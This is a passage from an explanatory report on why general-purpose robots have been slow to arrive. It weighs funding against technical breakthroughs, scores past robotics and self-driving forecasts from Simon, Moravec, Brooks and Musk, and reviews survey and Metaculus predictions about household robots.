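They also have to keep their models small enough to control a moving body. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026), in *Where Does a Robot Think*, put most leading robot models at 5 to 14 billion parameters, against trillions for the largest language models. A chatbot can answer slowly, but a robot's surroundings may change before a slow model responds. A data-centre chip also uses more power than a humanoid's whole body in normal motion. Larger models therefore have to run on a separate computer and send commands to the robot over a network. In one test, a single data-centre chip running a 14-billion-parameter model could control up to seven robots.

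More money can relax this limit. Amazon now runs a 62-billion-parameter model on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Chip supply also depends on incentives, and Nvidia has little reason to favour robot chips while the robot market is small and data-centre chips earn higher margins.

In 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube, though it usually failed on the hardest scrambles. By July 2021 the company had closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the work, said that progress was fast wherever data were plentiful and that robotics lacked data. OpenAI moved the researchers to other work and later built a new robotics team.

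The lack of money before 2022 doesn't by itself show that money was what robots needed, because low investment can result from technical difficulty as well as cause delay. Advocates of the incentive explanation can point to a company with exceptional talent and plenty of computation that left robotics because language models offered quicker returns. But the returns in robotics looked slow because of a technical problem.

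The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026) gives the International Federation of Robotics' latest count. Most of these machines repeat a fixed routine, and they already do the long, repetitive jobs that are most profitable to automate. A general-purpose robot has to be profitable in the jobs that remain. Epoch AI describes one view that few bottlenecks in manufacturing now come from manual dexterity, because narrow machines do the specialised work and people do the thinking. However, cheaper and more adaptable robots could serve small firms that can't afford a custom production line.

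Setting up a robot usually costs more than buying it, so a lower purchase price saves less than it seems to. If a robot costs $50,000 and fitting it to one job costs $100,000, halving the robot's price lowers the total only from $150,000 to $125,000. Eliminating the fitting would lower it to $50,000, so there has always been a large reward for making robots that can do many jobs without custom setup. That makes it harder to argue that nobody had a reason to try, although a company that pays for basic research can't keep all the benefits.

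**Cheap labour.** Agility Robotics rents out its humanoid Digit for about $8,500 a month, according to Beer (2026), in *AI Is Getting a Body*, who compares this with about $30 an hour for an American worker, including benefits and other employment costs. The number of hours the robot must work each month to pay for itself is

monthly fee ÷ (hourly cost of a worker × the robot's speed relative to a worker).

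At human speed, that is 283 hours a month, about as many as 1.6 full-time workers work. At half human speed it is 567 hours, or nearly 19 hours a day. Where a worker costs $5 an hour, even a robot as fast as a person would need 1,700 hours a month, but a month has only about 730.

Agility says it spends $10 to $12 an hour to run the robot and could eventually spend $2 or $3. Beer, whose firm invests in robotics, discounts these figures because Agility was preparing to list its shares. If the figures prove right, robots could compete in many more countries, but only at jobs they can do reliably.

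### The funding surge

*Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026) gives worldwide venture funding for robotics start-ups. F-Prime covers the Americas, Europe and Israel, and counts humanoids and robot foundation models separately. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports F-Prime's newer totals, which appear to cover the same regions.

| Year | Robotics start-ups worldwide (Javaheri) | All robotics, including self-driving vehicles (F-Prime; 2025 and 2026 from Faisal) | Humanoids and robot foundation models (F-Prime) |
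|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.2 billion | – | – |
| 2020 | $4.7 billion | – | – |
| 2021 | $13.3 billion | $18.9 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 2022 | $9.9 billion | $13.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 2023 | $10.3 billion | $8.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2024 | $13.7 billion | $19.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 2025 | $27.7 billion | $22.1 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 2026 | – | $60.7 billion (projected) | – |

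F-Prime's total for investment in all robotics was only about a sixth higher in 2025 than in 2021, but the share going to humanoids and robot foundation models rose from about half a percent to more than a quarter. Investors were already putting billions of dollars into robotics in 2021, but almost none of it went to general-purpose robots.

Much of the 2026 total went to areas that have little to do with robot hands, mainly self-driving vehicles and defence. It includes $16 billion for the robotaxi company Waymo. Of PitchBook's 2025 total, $8 billion also went to defence, mostly for drones. However, F-Prime's regions leave out China, where robotics funding has overtaken US funding, according to Liao's *China robot capital surges past US in global VC boom* (2026).

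Funding is also concentrated in large rounds. About four-fifths of the 2026 total went into rounds of $100 million or more, and F-Prime had already found that early and mid-sized rounds were flat over five years. A few companies can now afford huge datasets, but the number of small teams trying unusual ideas may not have grown much.

Investors now back robotics companies before they have sold many robots. Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026) reports that Figure reached a valuation of $39 billion after shipping about 150 robots. FANUC, the world's largest maker of industrial robots, was worth about $36 billion, with more than a million robots installed.

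### What the surge can show

Funding for general-purpose robots took off in 2024, and by late 2026 robots could do some rehearsed tasks with 99% success and complete just over half of their chores in unfamiliar homes. This is roughly what the incentive explanation predicted. *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) also fits this progress, since it found that robot performance improves with data and computation in a regular way.

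Most of the successful robots use broad pretraining, which has become affordable to many more companies. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models trained for single tasks, using 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. Epoch AI reports that the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly every task.

But the surge in investment is a poor natural experiment. In the bracero case, the government removed the workers for political reasons unrelated to tomato machines, so later changes on the farms that lost most workers were probably effects of the shortage. Investors, by contrast, turned to robots largely because AI had improved. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Google DeepMind introduced the term "vision-language-action model" with RT-2 in July 2023. Several of RT-2's researchers helped found Physical Intelligence the following year. The method came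 before most of the money, and some of the later progress might still have happened with smaller budgets, though more slowly.

Language models improved during the same years, which makes the effect of robotics funding even harder to isolate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that the two fields are only weakly linked, because robotics companies mostly use small vision-language models and scale up on their own data. If so, the companies' own spending explains more of their progress. But the vision-language models they start from came from the much larger investment in software AI.

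A fall in funding for reasons unrelated to the technology would be a better test, and self-driving cars came close to having one. F-Prime reports that funding for the field fell from $9.7 billion in 2021 to $2.2 billion in 2023, while interest rates rose and investors retreated from risky companies in general. Waymo, backed by Google's parent company, kept going and is now, by F-Prime's account, the only company in the West with meaningful deployments. Long-term funding evidently mattered, but it wasn't sufficient, since General Motors also spent heavily on robotaxis and gave up.

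### Cheaper robots

In 2010 Willow Garage sold the PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, for $400,000. Unitree launched its G1 humanoid in 2024 at $16,000, although versions that researchers can program cost considerably more. It followed with a smaller humanoid in 2025 at about $6,000. Prices have not fallen everywhere, however, and Epoch AI estimates that the box-unloading robot Stretch costs $300,000 to $500,000.

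The PR2 gives some idea of what expensive hardware could do before modern AI. Researchers at Berkeley programmed one to fold towels in 2010, and it took about 25 minutes per towel. DYNA's robot now folds a napkin in under two minutes. Napkins are easier to fold, but the PR2's arms could move much faster than the towel-folding program moved them, so most of the improvement must come from software.

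Cheap robots have found many buyers. Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by HumanoidMegaHub. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. If price had been the main obstacle to useful work, factories and homes should have accounted for more of that growth. However, cheap humanoids have been on sale for only two years, and their software is still improving.

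The clearest evidence comes from household robots. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are already a $10 billion market, even though each does only one job. Epoch AI expects a large market for a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability, even at about $20,000. 1X offers its Neo humanoid at that price, so reliability is what is missing.

### How far the cases separate the explanations

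The bracero study best separates the incentive explanation from the breakthrough explanation, because the labour shortage came from outside the industry and affected crops with and without a working machine at the same time. It supports the incentive explanation where the machine existed and the breakthrough explanation where it didn't, at least for the first few years. Car assembly also supports the breakthrough explanation, over decades of high wages and steady demand. Foxconn and fruit picking add little, since cheap or seasonal labour could explain both. Japan's care robots are somewhat stronger evidence against the incentive explanation, because most care homes didn't use them even though subsidies covered part of the cost.

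None of these buyers paid for general research on the scale that investors have since 2024, so the cases can't rule out that a much larger effort would have brought robots sooner. The recent surge in investment shows that money speeds up progress once a promising method exists. It doesn't show that the same money would have produced the method, since the method came largely from research on language and images.

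## The record of past robotics forecasts

Investors who have put billions of dollars into humanoids since 2024 are relying on forecasts of when the machines will be useful. People have made such forecasts for more than sixty years, and many of the predicted dates have passed. These past forecasts are a useful guide only where they predicted something an observer could check.

### Forecasts that have come due

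Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made the most famous early forecast when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the remark to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016) traces it to 1960 in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* People rarely quote the exception that follows, in which Simon expected workers to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as "flexible manipulation of those parts of the environment that are relatively rough". He was far too optimistic about what machines would do by 1980, but he was right that physical manipulation would be among the last kinds of work machines took over.

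Moravec expected general-purpose robots to arrive in four generations, which his 1999 book *Robot* placed ten years apart. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that by 2010, person-sized robots with the mental abilities of a lizard would do "simple chores, such as vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage". The second generation, comparable to mice, would learn from rewards and penalties, and the third, comparable to monkeys, would rehearse tasks in simulation. By 2040, robots would match people intellectually.

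In his 2007 article *A Robot in Every Home*, Bill Gates compared robotics to the early personal computer business. He envisioned robots as "a nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives" but set no date. In 2009, American roboticists gave Congress a roadmap with goals 5, 10 and 15 years ahead. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers about when machines would be able to do particular tasks. The survey dates below are those by which the typical respondent thought there was a 50% chance of success.

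Elon Musk has given many dates for Tesla's humanoid, Optimus. In July 2024 he promised "genuinely useful humanoid robots in low production for Tesla internal use next year".

| Forecast | What had to happen | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1999 | Person-sized robots vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out garbage | 2010 | Missed |
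| Moravec, 1999 | General-purpose robots improve at their jobs through rewards and penalties | 2020 | Missed as a product, though laboratory robots learned this way |
| Gates, 2007 | Robots become nearly ubiquitous in daily life | No date | Impossible to score |
| US roadmap, 2009 | Hands with touch sensing almost as dense as a person's reliably manipulate the objects that factory workers handle | 2024 | Missed |
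| AI researchers, 2016 | A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | About 2022 | Missed |
| AI researchers, 2016 | A robot with general-purpose hardware builds any LEGO set from its instructions | About 2024 | Apparently missed |
| AI researchers, 2016 | A two-legged robot beats the fastest people over 5 kilometres of city streets | About 2028 | Probably within reach by 2026 |
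| Musk, 2021 | Tesla has a humanoid prototype | 2022 | Met |
| Musk, 2024 | Tesla uses "genuinely useful" humanoids itself | 2025 | Missed: in January 2026 Musk said Optimus was still in research and development |

Small differences in wording can change these verdicts. Robots do fold laundry in 2026, so a forecast that said only "fold laundry" would have come true. The researchers' forecast fails because it required a shop worker's speed, and DYNA's robot reached only about 60% of a person's speed even on napkins. The running forecast was for 5 kilometres. A humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, but elite runners keep a faster pace over 5 kilometres, so the half-marathon result doesn't strictly settle the forecast.

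### Moravec's test of his own theory

Moravec did predict one product well. He thought a mass market would begin with small robot vacuum cleaners, and the Roomba went on sale in 2002. He also knew that customers had rejected earlier mobile robots because they were unreliable. Customers wanted six months of work without serious trouble, but some machines ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in corners, rolled over employees' feet or fell down stairs.

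He blamed weak computers and expected about 5 billion instructions per second to be enough for the robots he forecast for 2010. Ordinary computers passed that speed by then, but the robots didn't appear.

Moravec said he would be wrong that computing power was the key if robots still lacked some skills even with enough power to match a whole brain. Robot computers such as Jetson Thor now exceed his estimate of the brain's speed, though not of its memory, and robots still lack skilled handling. This is evidence against his view, but not yet strong evidence, because developers have had such computers for only a short time and robot hands are improving quickly.

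Moravec's forecast dates also moved. He recalled in 2004 that he had once thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build a computer as powerful as the brain in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he thought it would take about 20 years, with as much effort as weapons laboratories received. In the mid-1980s he gave up on special funding and extrapolated the falling price of computers, which suggested that a $10,000 machine would match the brain's computing power by 2020 or 2030. Moravec (2003) expected robots to reach human-scale intelligence before 2050.

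Nobody can score the two earliest forecasts, because they depended on funding that never came. Supporters of the incentive explanation could argue that this was a missed chance. But Moravec was forecasting computing power, which has not been enough by itself to produce human-level robots.

### Self-driving cars from demonstration to service

Self-driving cars are the most complete example, because companies made dated promises, spent billions of dollars and eventually sold a service to the public. Early demonstrations were impressive. In 1987 a van from Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. In 1995 a vehicle from Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States, a trip of over 4,000 kilometres, driving itself more than 95% of the time. Even if a vehicle drives 95% of a trip that long, a person still has to drive about 200 kilometres.

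By 2015 many people in the industry thought self-driving was nearly solved. Understanding AI describes a talk that year by Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo. Urmson said his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he never got one. In 2016 Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. John Zimmer, then president of Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years and that owning a car would "go the way of the DVD" by 2025.

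*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) revisits a chart of 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due, and none of those had come true, even late. Brooks doesn't say how the predictions were selected, so the chart can't show what share of all such forecasts failed, but some of the executives had inside knowledge of the work.

Although nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 and was operating in 11 cities by September 2026. Understanding AI says Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do within the areas the service covers. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, reports that Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which is a large fleet for a robot company but a tiny share of the city's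 cars.

People also still help the cars. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes three groups:

- customer agents, whom passengers can call when something goes wrong
- remote operators, who look through a car's cameras and tell it, for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power
- gig workers, who go to the car to shut a door that a passenger left open

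Waymo doesn't publish how often its remote operators step in. Brooks says people believe it happens every few miles, but that estimate is too rough to calculate costs from.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how this arrangement can fail. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the traffic jams. Waymo paused the service.

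Average figures can hide this risk. Suppose each car needs one minute of remote help an hour. One operator could handle up to 60 cars if their requests never overlapped. But if a power cut means all 60 need help at once, the last car waits about an hour. Home robots that depend on remote operators could have the same problem after a faulty software update.

### What filled the years between

Much of the delay came from situations that rarely occur. In late 2025, a Waymo car came down the steep street where Brooks lives while a delivery truck was being unloaded, with a pallet sticking out past the truck's side. The car tried three times to squeeze past. Brooks stood in front of it each time because he was afraid it would hit the delivery driver, whom it seemed not to have detected. He thinks any human driver would have understood the scene and turned around. A car can drive thousands of kilometres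 without meeting this problem, but a large fleet will meet some problem of this kind every day.

The rest of the work had little to do with steering. Waymo had to train more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars. It also needed permits, depots, people to clean the cars and plug them in, and a great deal of capital. Brooks notes that all three companies to run driverless taxi services in the United States have had large corporate owners, and one of the three companies still failed. Cruise, owned by General Motors, suspended its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. General Motors closed Cruise the following year.

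Progress has not been steady since then either. Waymo stopped using motorways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, Brooks reports.

### Are household robots in the same position?

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins write that robot manipulation in 2026 feels like self-driving did in 2015, with a real breakthrough and many start-ups. The comparison is good in that homes contain at least as many surprises as streets, and home robots, like self-driving cars, may depend on remote operators.

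Household robots have some advantages over self-driving cars. Understanding AI points out that the robots' mistakes are less likely to kill anyone. A robot on wheels can usually stop when it is unsure, whereas a car that stops in traffic creates a new danger. A household robot can also be useful before it can do every chore, whereas a taxi has to complete the whole trip. A family might buy a robot that only folds laundry.

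Housework is harder than driving in other ways. A car has three main controls, for steering, power and braking, while Brooks counts around 80 joints in a humanoid with fingers. Most housework requires contact with objects, which drivers try to avoid. Roads have standard signs and written rules, which kitchens lack. Carmakers had been mass-producing reliable cars for a century before anyone tried to remove the driver, whereas robot makers have to perfect the hands and the software at the same time.

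The delay that the comparison predicts depends on the starting point. Waymo's first public service without drivers came 33 years after Dickmanns's van but only five years after the promises of 2015, and Waymo took another six years to reach 11 cities. If Tellex and Watkins are right that 2026 is for household robots what 2015 was for self-driving cars, a limited household service would arrive around 2031 and one as widespread as Waymo around 2037. But it would be just as reasonable to apply the 33-year count from 2010, when a robot at Berkeley first folded towels, and the history of one technology isn't enough to decide between the two.

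### Brooks's 2018 predictions

Brooks has one of the best-known records of sceptical forecasting. In January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. Most are in the form "no earlier than" a given year. Some say "by" a given year, and a few say "not in my lifetime", which he defines as after 2049. The ones most relevant here are:

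| What Brooks predicted | His date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts language models, which took off in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offers something close to this, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo operates in 11 cities |
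| A laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2026 | Brooks had seen none by July |
| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | Brooks sees no solid demonstration of even one such task |
| A robot that takes a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, use no earlier than 2028 | Brooks has seen no plausible demonstration |
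| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Not yet due |

He judges that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He deserves credit for publishing dated predictions when executives were promising much more, and for reviewing them in public, but his success rate is less impressive than it looks.

A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if it happens before 2028, so it is correct even if the event happens in 2060 or never. Brooks predicted in 2018 that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. In 2025 their share was below 8.5%. He counts the prediction as correct, but calls the date "probably wildly optimistic".

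A probability would have been more informative. Forecasters often use the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose no delivery robot of the kind in the table is in use before 2028. Someone who gave it a 2% chance scores 0.0004, and someone who gave it 45% scores about 0.2. Both could have written "no earlier than 2028", and Brooks's method would treat them as equally good.

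In July 2026 Brooks graded seven predictions before their dates had arrived. Six were "no earlier than" predictions, and he marked them as safe. In the seventh, he had predicted that regular tourist flights to the edge of space would begin by 2026, and he conceded that this deadline was too optimistic. The grades show how much a prediction's format affects its score, though grading these predictions early was mostly reasonable. Waymo, for example, would have to expand to about five times as many cities in a year and a half to disprove his prediction about 50 cities.

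**Shifting criteria.** Brooks grades his own predictions, so he also decides what they meant. The hardest case is Waymo's service in San Francisco. He wrote in January 2025 that it "looks and feels like" the taxi service he expected no earlier than 2032, but he doesn't count it because people help the cars remotely. In 2018, people commonly took "driverless" to exclude such help, but his original predictions never mentioned it.

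In July 2026 he relaxed the definition to allow remote help for the prediction about 50 cities, which he would still win. Under the same rule, his 2032 prediction would probably have been about eight years too pessimistic. He could still object that the prediction specified "arbitrary" locations and Waymo sometimes won't drop him at his own door.

He judged his forecast of the "next big thing" in AI more generously. Whether language models are "beyond deep learning" is debatable, since they are built from deep neural networks. But he had also said that the key idea would already have been published, and the paper that introduced the transformer had appeared seven months before he made the forecast.

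Brooks's prediction about robots getting around homes may soon need to be judged too. In July he dismissed the "homes" in humanoid videos as film sets with wide, clear walkways. Three months later Figure tested its humanoid in 30 real homes, so that objection no longer applies to every demonstration. Tidying living rooms and making beds might still not meet his criterion, which includes steps and narrow gaps between furniture.

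In 2025, Brooks made a new prediction that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. It will be hard to score because it includes no number.

### How long technologies take to spread

Brooks explains his caution in the essay on time scales, published in August 2026. He argues that people confuse four processes that move at very different speeds:

- New research ideas take ten to twenty years, and sometimes far longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration.
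- Hype can spread in months. In San Francisco, advertisements for AI agents went from nonexistent in mid-2025 to covering the city's buses a year later.
- Wide deployment typically takes at least 20 years for software and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use.

His account of neural networks illustrates the first of these. A mathematical model of a neuron appeared in 1943 and took its modern form in 1960, and the networks that transformed computer vision appeared in 2012. He says that once an idea works in the laboratory, improvements may arrive every six months, which makes people expect everything else to move as quickly.

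The distinction is useful for judging robot forecasts. A household robot could improve at that pace in demonstrations and still need many years of repairs, safety approvals and factory building before it did much of the world's housework. The numbers are less reliable than the distinction, because Brooks chose the examples and gave no rule for when each process starts or ends.

A reader of the essay asked whether the cycles were getting shorter. Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake and said there was no reason to assume they were. But his January scorecard already contains one counterexample, the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which he admits surprised him. Its total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, an increase of about 38% a year in complicated hardware. Rockets are an unusual case, since SpaceX was the customer for about half of the launches and didn't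 have to wait for buyers to change their habits.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

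| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes people | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
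| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. The largest error came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

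One of Todd's explanations, that forecasters tend to count percentage points, also applies to robots. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial beside one from 10% to 20%, but both represent the same amount of progress if scores grow by a constant factor. People who dismiss a robot because it succeeds only 5% of the time could be making the same error.

The revenue figure is also evidence against Brooks's time scale for software, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than four years before July 2026. It is weaker evidence about robots, because customers can use a chatbot on phones and computers they already own, while every new robot has to be built in a factory.

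Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds none. The forecasts that were too slow were about what AI could do and what customers would pay for. This pattern fits Brooks's distinction between a new ability and its consequences.

### Do errors depend on the kind of task?

The 2016 survey gives the cleanest comparison, because the same group of researchers made all its forecasts at the same time. They were too optimistic about handling, with dates of about 2022 for laundry and 2024 for LEGO. They were probably too pessimistic about running, and they were most pessimistic about thinking. Their median forecast was that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard American mathematics competition for students, around 2050, but it had done so by 2025.

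Running improved especially fast. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres, and a year later the winning time was under nine seconds. Anyone who judged the technology by the 2025 race would have badly underestimated how fast robots would soon run.

So forecasters seem to overestimate progress in handling objects and underestimate progress in movement and thinking. This pattern makes sense, since thinking and running can improve through vast amounts of practice on computers, while physical contact is difficult to simulate. But it is based on few forecasts, and driving doesn't fit it well. Although driving is a form of movement, experts were far too optimistic about it, perhaps because a driver also has to interpret what other people are doing.

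The date of a forecast may matter as much as the task. Simon's and Moravec's forecasts and the 2009 roadmap all came before robots could learn from large collections of data. Since then, at least one sceptic, Holson, has been too pessimistic about handling. His household challenges included tasks that he expected to take years, and robots did most of them within months. Musk's forecasts from the same period were still too optimistic. However, Holson was predicting a first demonstration and Musk was predicting useful work, so both errors are consistent with demonstrations arriving quickly and products slowly.

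### Which forecasts people remember

The famous examples are a biased sample, because a confident prediction that fails makes a better story than a cautious one. Some were also misreported. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human, enough to "grease a car" and "play office politics". Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found other serious errors in the article. Its writer described a Stanford robot that could barely navigate straight corridors as almost ready to explore the moon.

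Other experts made forecasts so cautious that nobody could prove them wrong. In 1978 a reporter quoted John McCarthy as saying that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away", which meant between 1983 and 2478.

Collections of old forecasts can still be unrepresentative. Muehlhauser examined 65 published predictions about AI and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Most early AI papers included no forecast of timing. Their authors may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky and had less reason to write about it.

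Surveys are less prone to this bias because they also record cautious answers. In 1972 researchers asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. The last group, which was the largest, had been proved right by 2022.

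## What surveys and prediction platforms expect

The most quoted expert forecasts of AI leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders every month and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. One wave covered robotics, but the panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) concerns only jobs that are mainly non-physical. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such job, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

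The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, experts' median date for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median, on the same condition, is 2047. Including the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the date by which they see a 50% chance to about 2057. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% in the conditional forecast (50% divided by 80%), which is halfway between the levels experts gave for 2050 and 2065.

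None of this limits when robots could arrive. Cleaning a house and outperforming nine in ten lawyers are different abilities, and a system could have one without the other.

A median also leaves out much of the uncertainty in experts' forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

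The wording of the panel's questions has also caused trouble. In one early question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would later pick each one. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to how the question framed the scenarios. Other critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute then revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

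### Every task or every job

Surveys of AI researchers also cover physical work. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2016 survey with the laundry and LEGO forecasts, questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

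The two events should be nearly the same, since a job consists of tasks. Both questions were about whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, so weak demand can't explain the 69-year gap. The gap more likely arose because respondents to the second question had first considered particular occupations, such as surgeon, which may have brought more obstacles to mind.

Both events require machines that can do plumbing and surgery, so human-level robotics would have to arrive no later than either one. These researchers' answers therefore imply at least an even chance of it by 2047 or by 2116, depending on which question they were asked. In the 2022 survey, a year earlier, those dates were 2060 and 2164.

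### Robot forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of specific events, giving more weight to recent forecasts. Its questions about robots are much narrower than the surveys'. In the table, each range runs from the date by which the event has a forecast 25% chance of happening to the date by which it has a 75% chance.

| What has to happen | Latest estimate found | Forecasters | Earlier estimate |
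|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video sells for under $20,000 before 2030 | 74% (July 2026) | 112 | 42% (October 2025) |
| Tesla mass-produces humanoids by the end of 2027 | 33% (after October 2025) | 162 | 18% (October 2025) |
| American consumers can get a Tesla humanoid | May 2029, range July 2027 to June 2033 (October 2025) | 161 | – |
| Commercial robots build a personal computer on their own | August 2030 (June 2026) | 19 | – |
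| A reliable and general household robot exists | August 2032, range April 2029 to June 2038 (November 2025) | 53 | – |
| General-purpose robots build a small house on their own | August 2032 (December 2026) | 16 | – |
| A robot on public sale changes a baby's diaper reliably and safely | July 2041 (November 2025) | 18 | June 2040, range May 2033 to December 2060 (October 2024) |
| Number of humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031 | 3.5 million (October 2025) | 23 | 4.7 million (November 2024) |

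The estimated probability of a cheap robot that learns from video rose by 32 percentage points in nine months. The price condition was already easy to meet, because several humanoids cost less than $20,000. Learning from video is harder. Skild AI's S1 attempted unfamiliar tasks that way in August 2026, a month after the 74% estimate.

Metaculus' estimate of the chance that Tesla would mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027 also rose, from 18% in an October 2025 listing to 33% in a later copy of *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024). The estimate moved 15 points in a single week, which may account for the whole rise. The forecast date for a diaper-changing robot became 13 months later over a 13-month period, so the expected wait did not shrink.

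Some estimates seem to include forecasts that nobody has updated. In December 2024, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* was September 2026. By November 2025 the median had moved to March 2027, but the estimate still included a 25% chance of a date before the end of April 2025, which had already passed. Some forecasters probably never returned to the question, since only five people had joined it in eleven months, though they may have thought that a robot had met the condition unnoticed.

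The median sales forecast in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) looks much too high, at 3.5 million for domestic tasks alone. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoids of every kind in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grow at a steady rate in between, the five-year total would be about 2.4 million. Fortune also calls the household humanoid "a 2040s story" and expects factories and warehouses to adopt humanoids first.

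Even the bank's forecast of 90,000 may be too optimistic. Makers shipped just over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, so they would have to ship more than 50,000 in the last three months to reach it.

### Manifold's household robot

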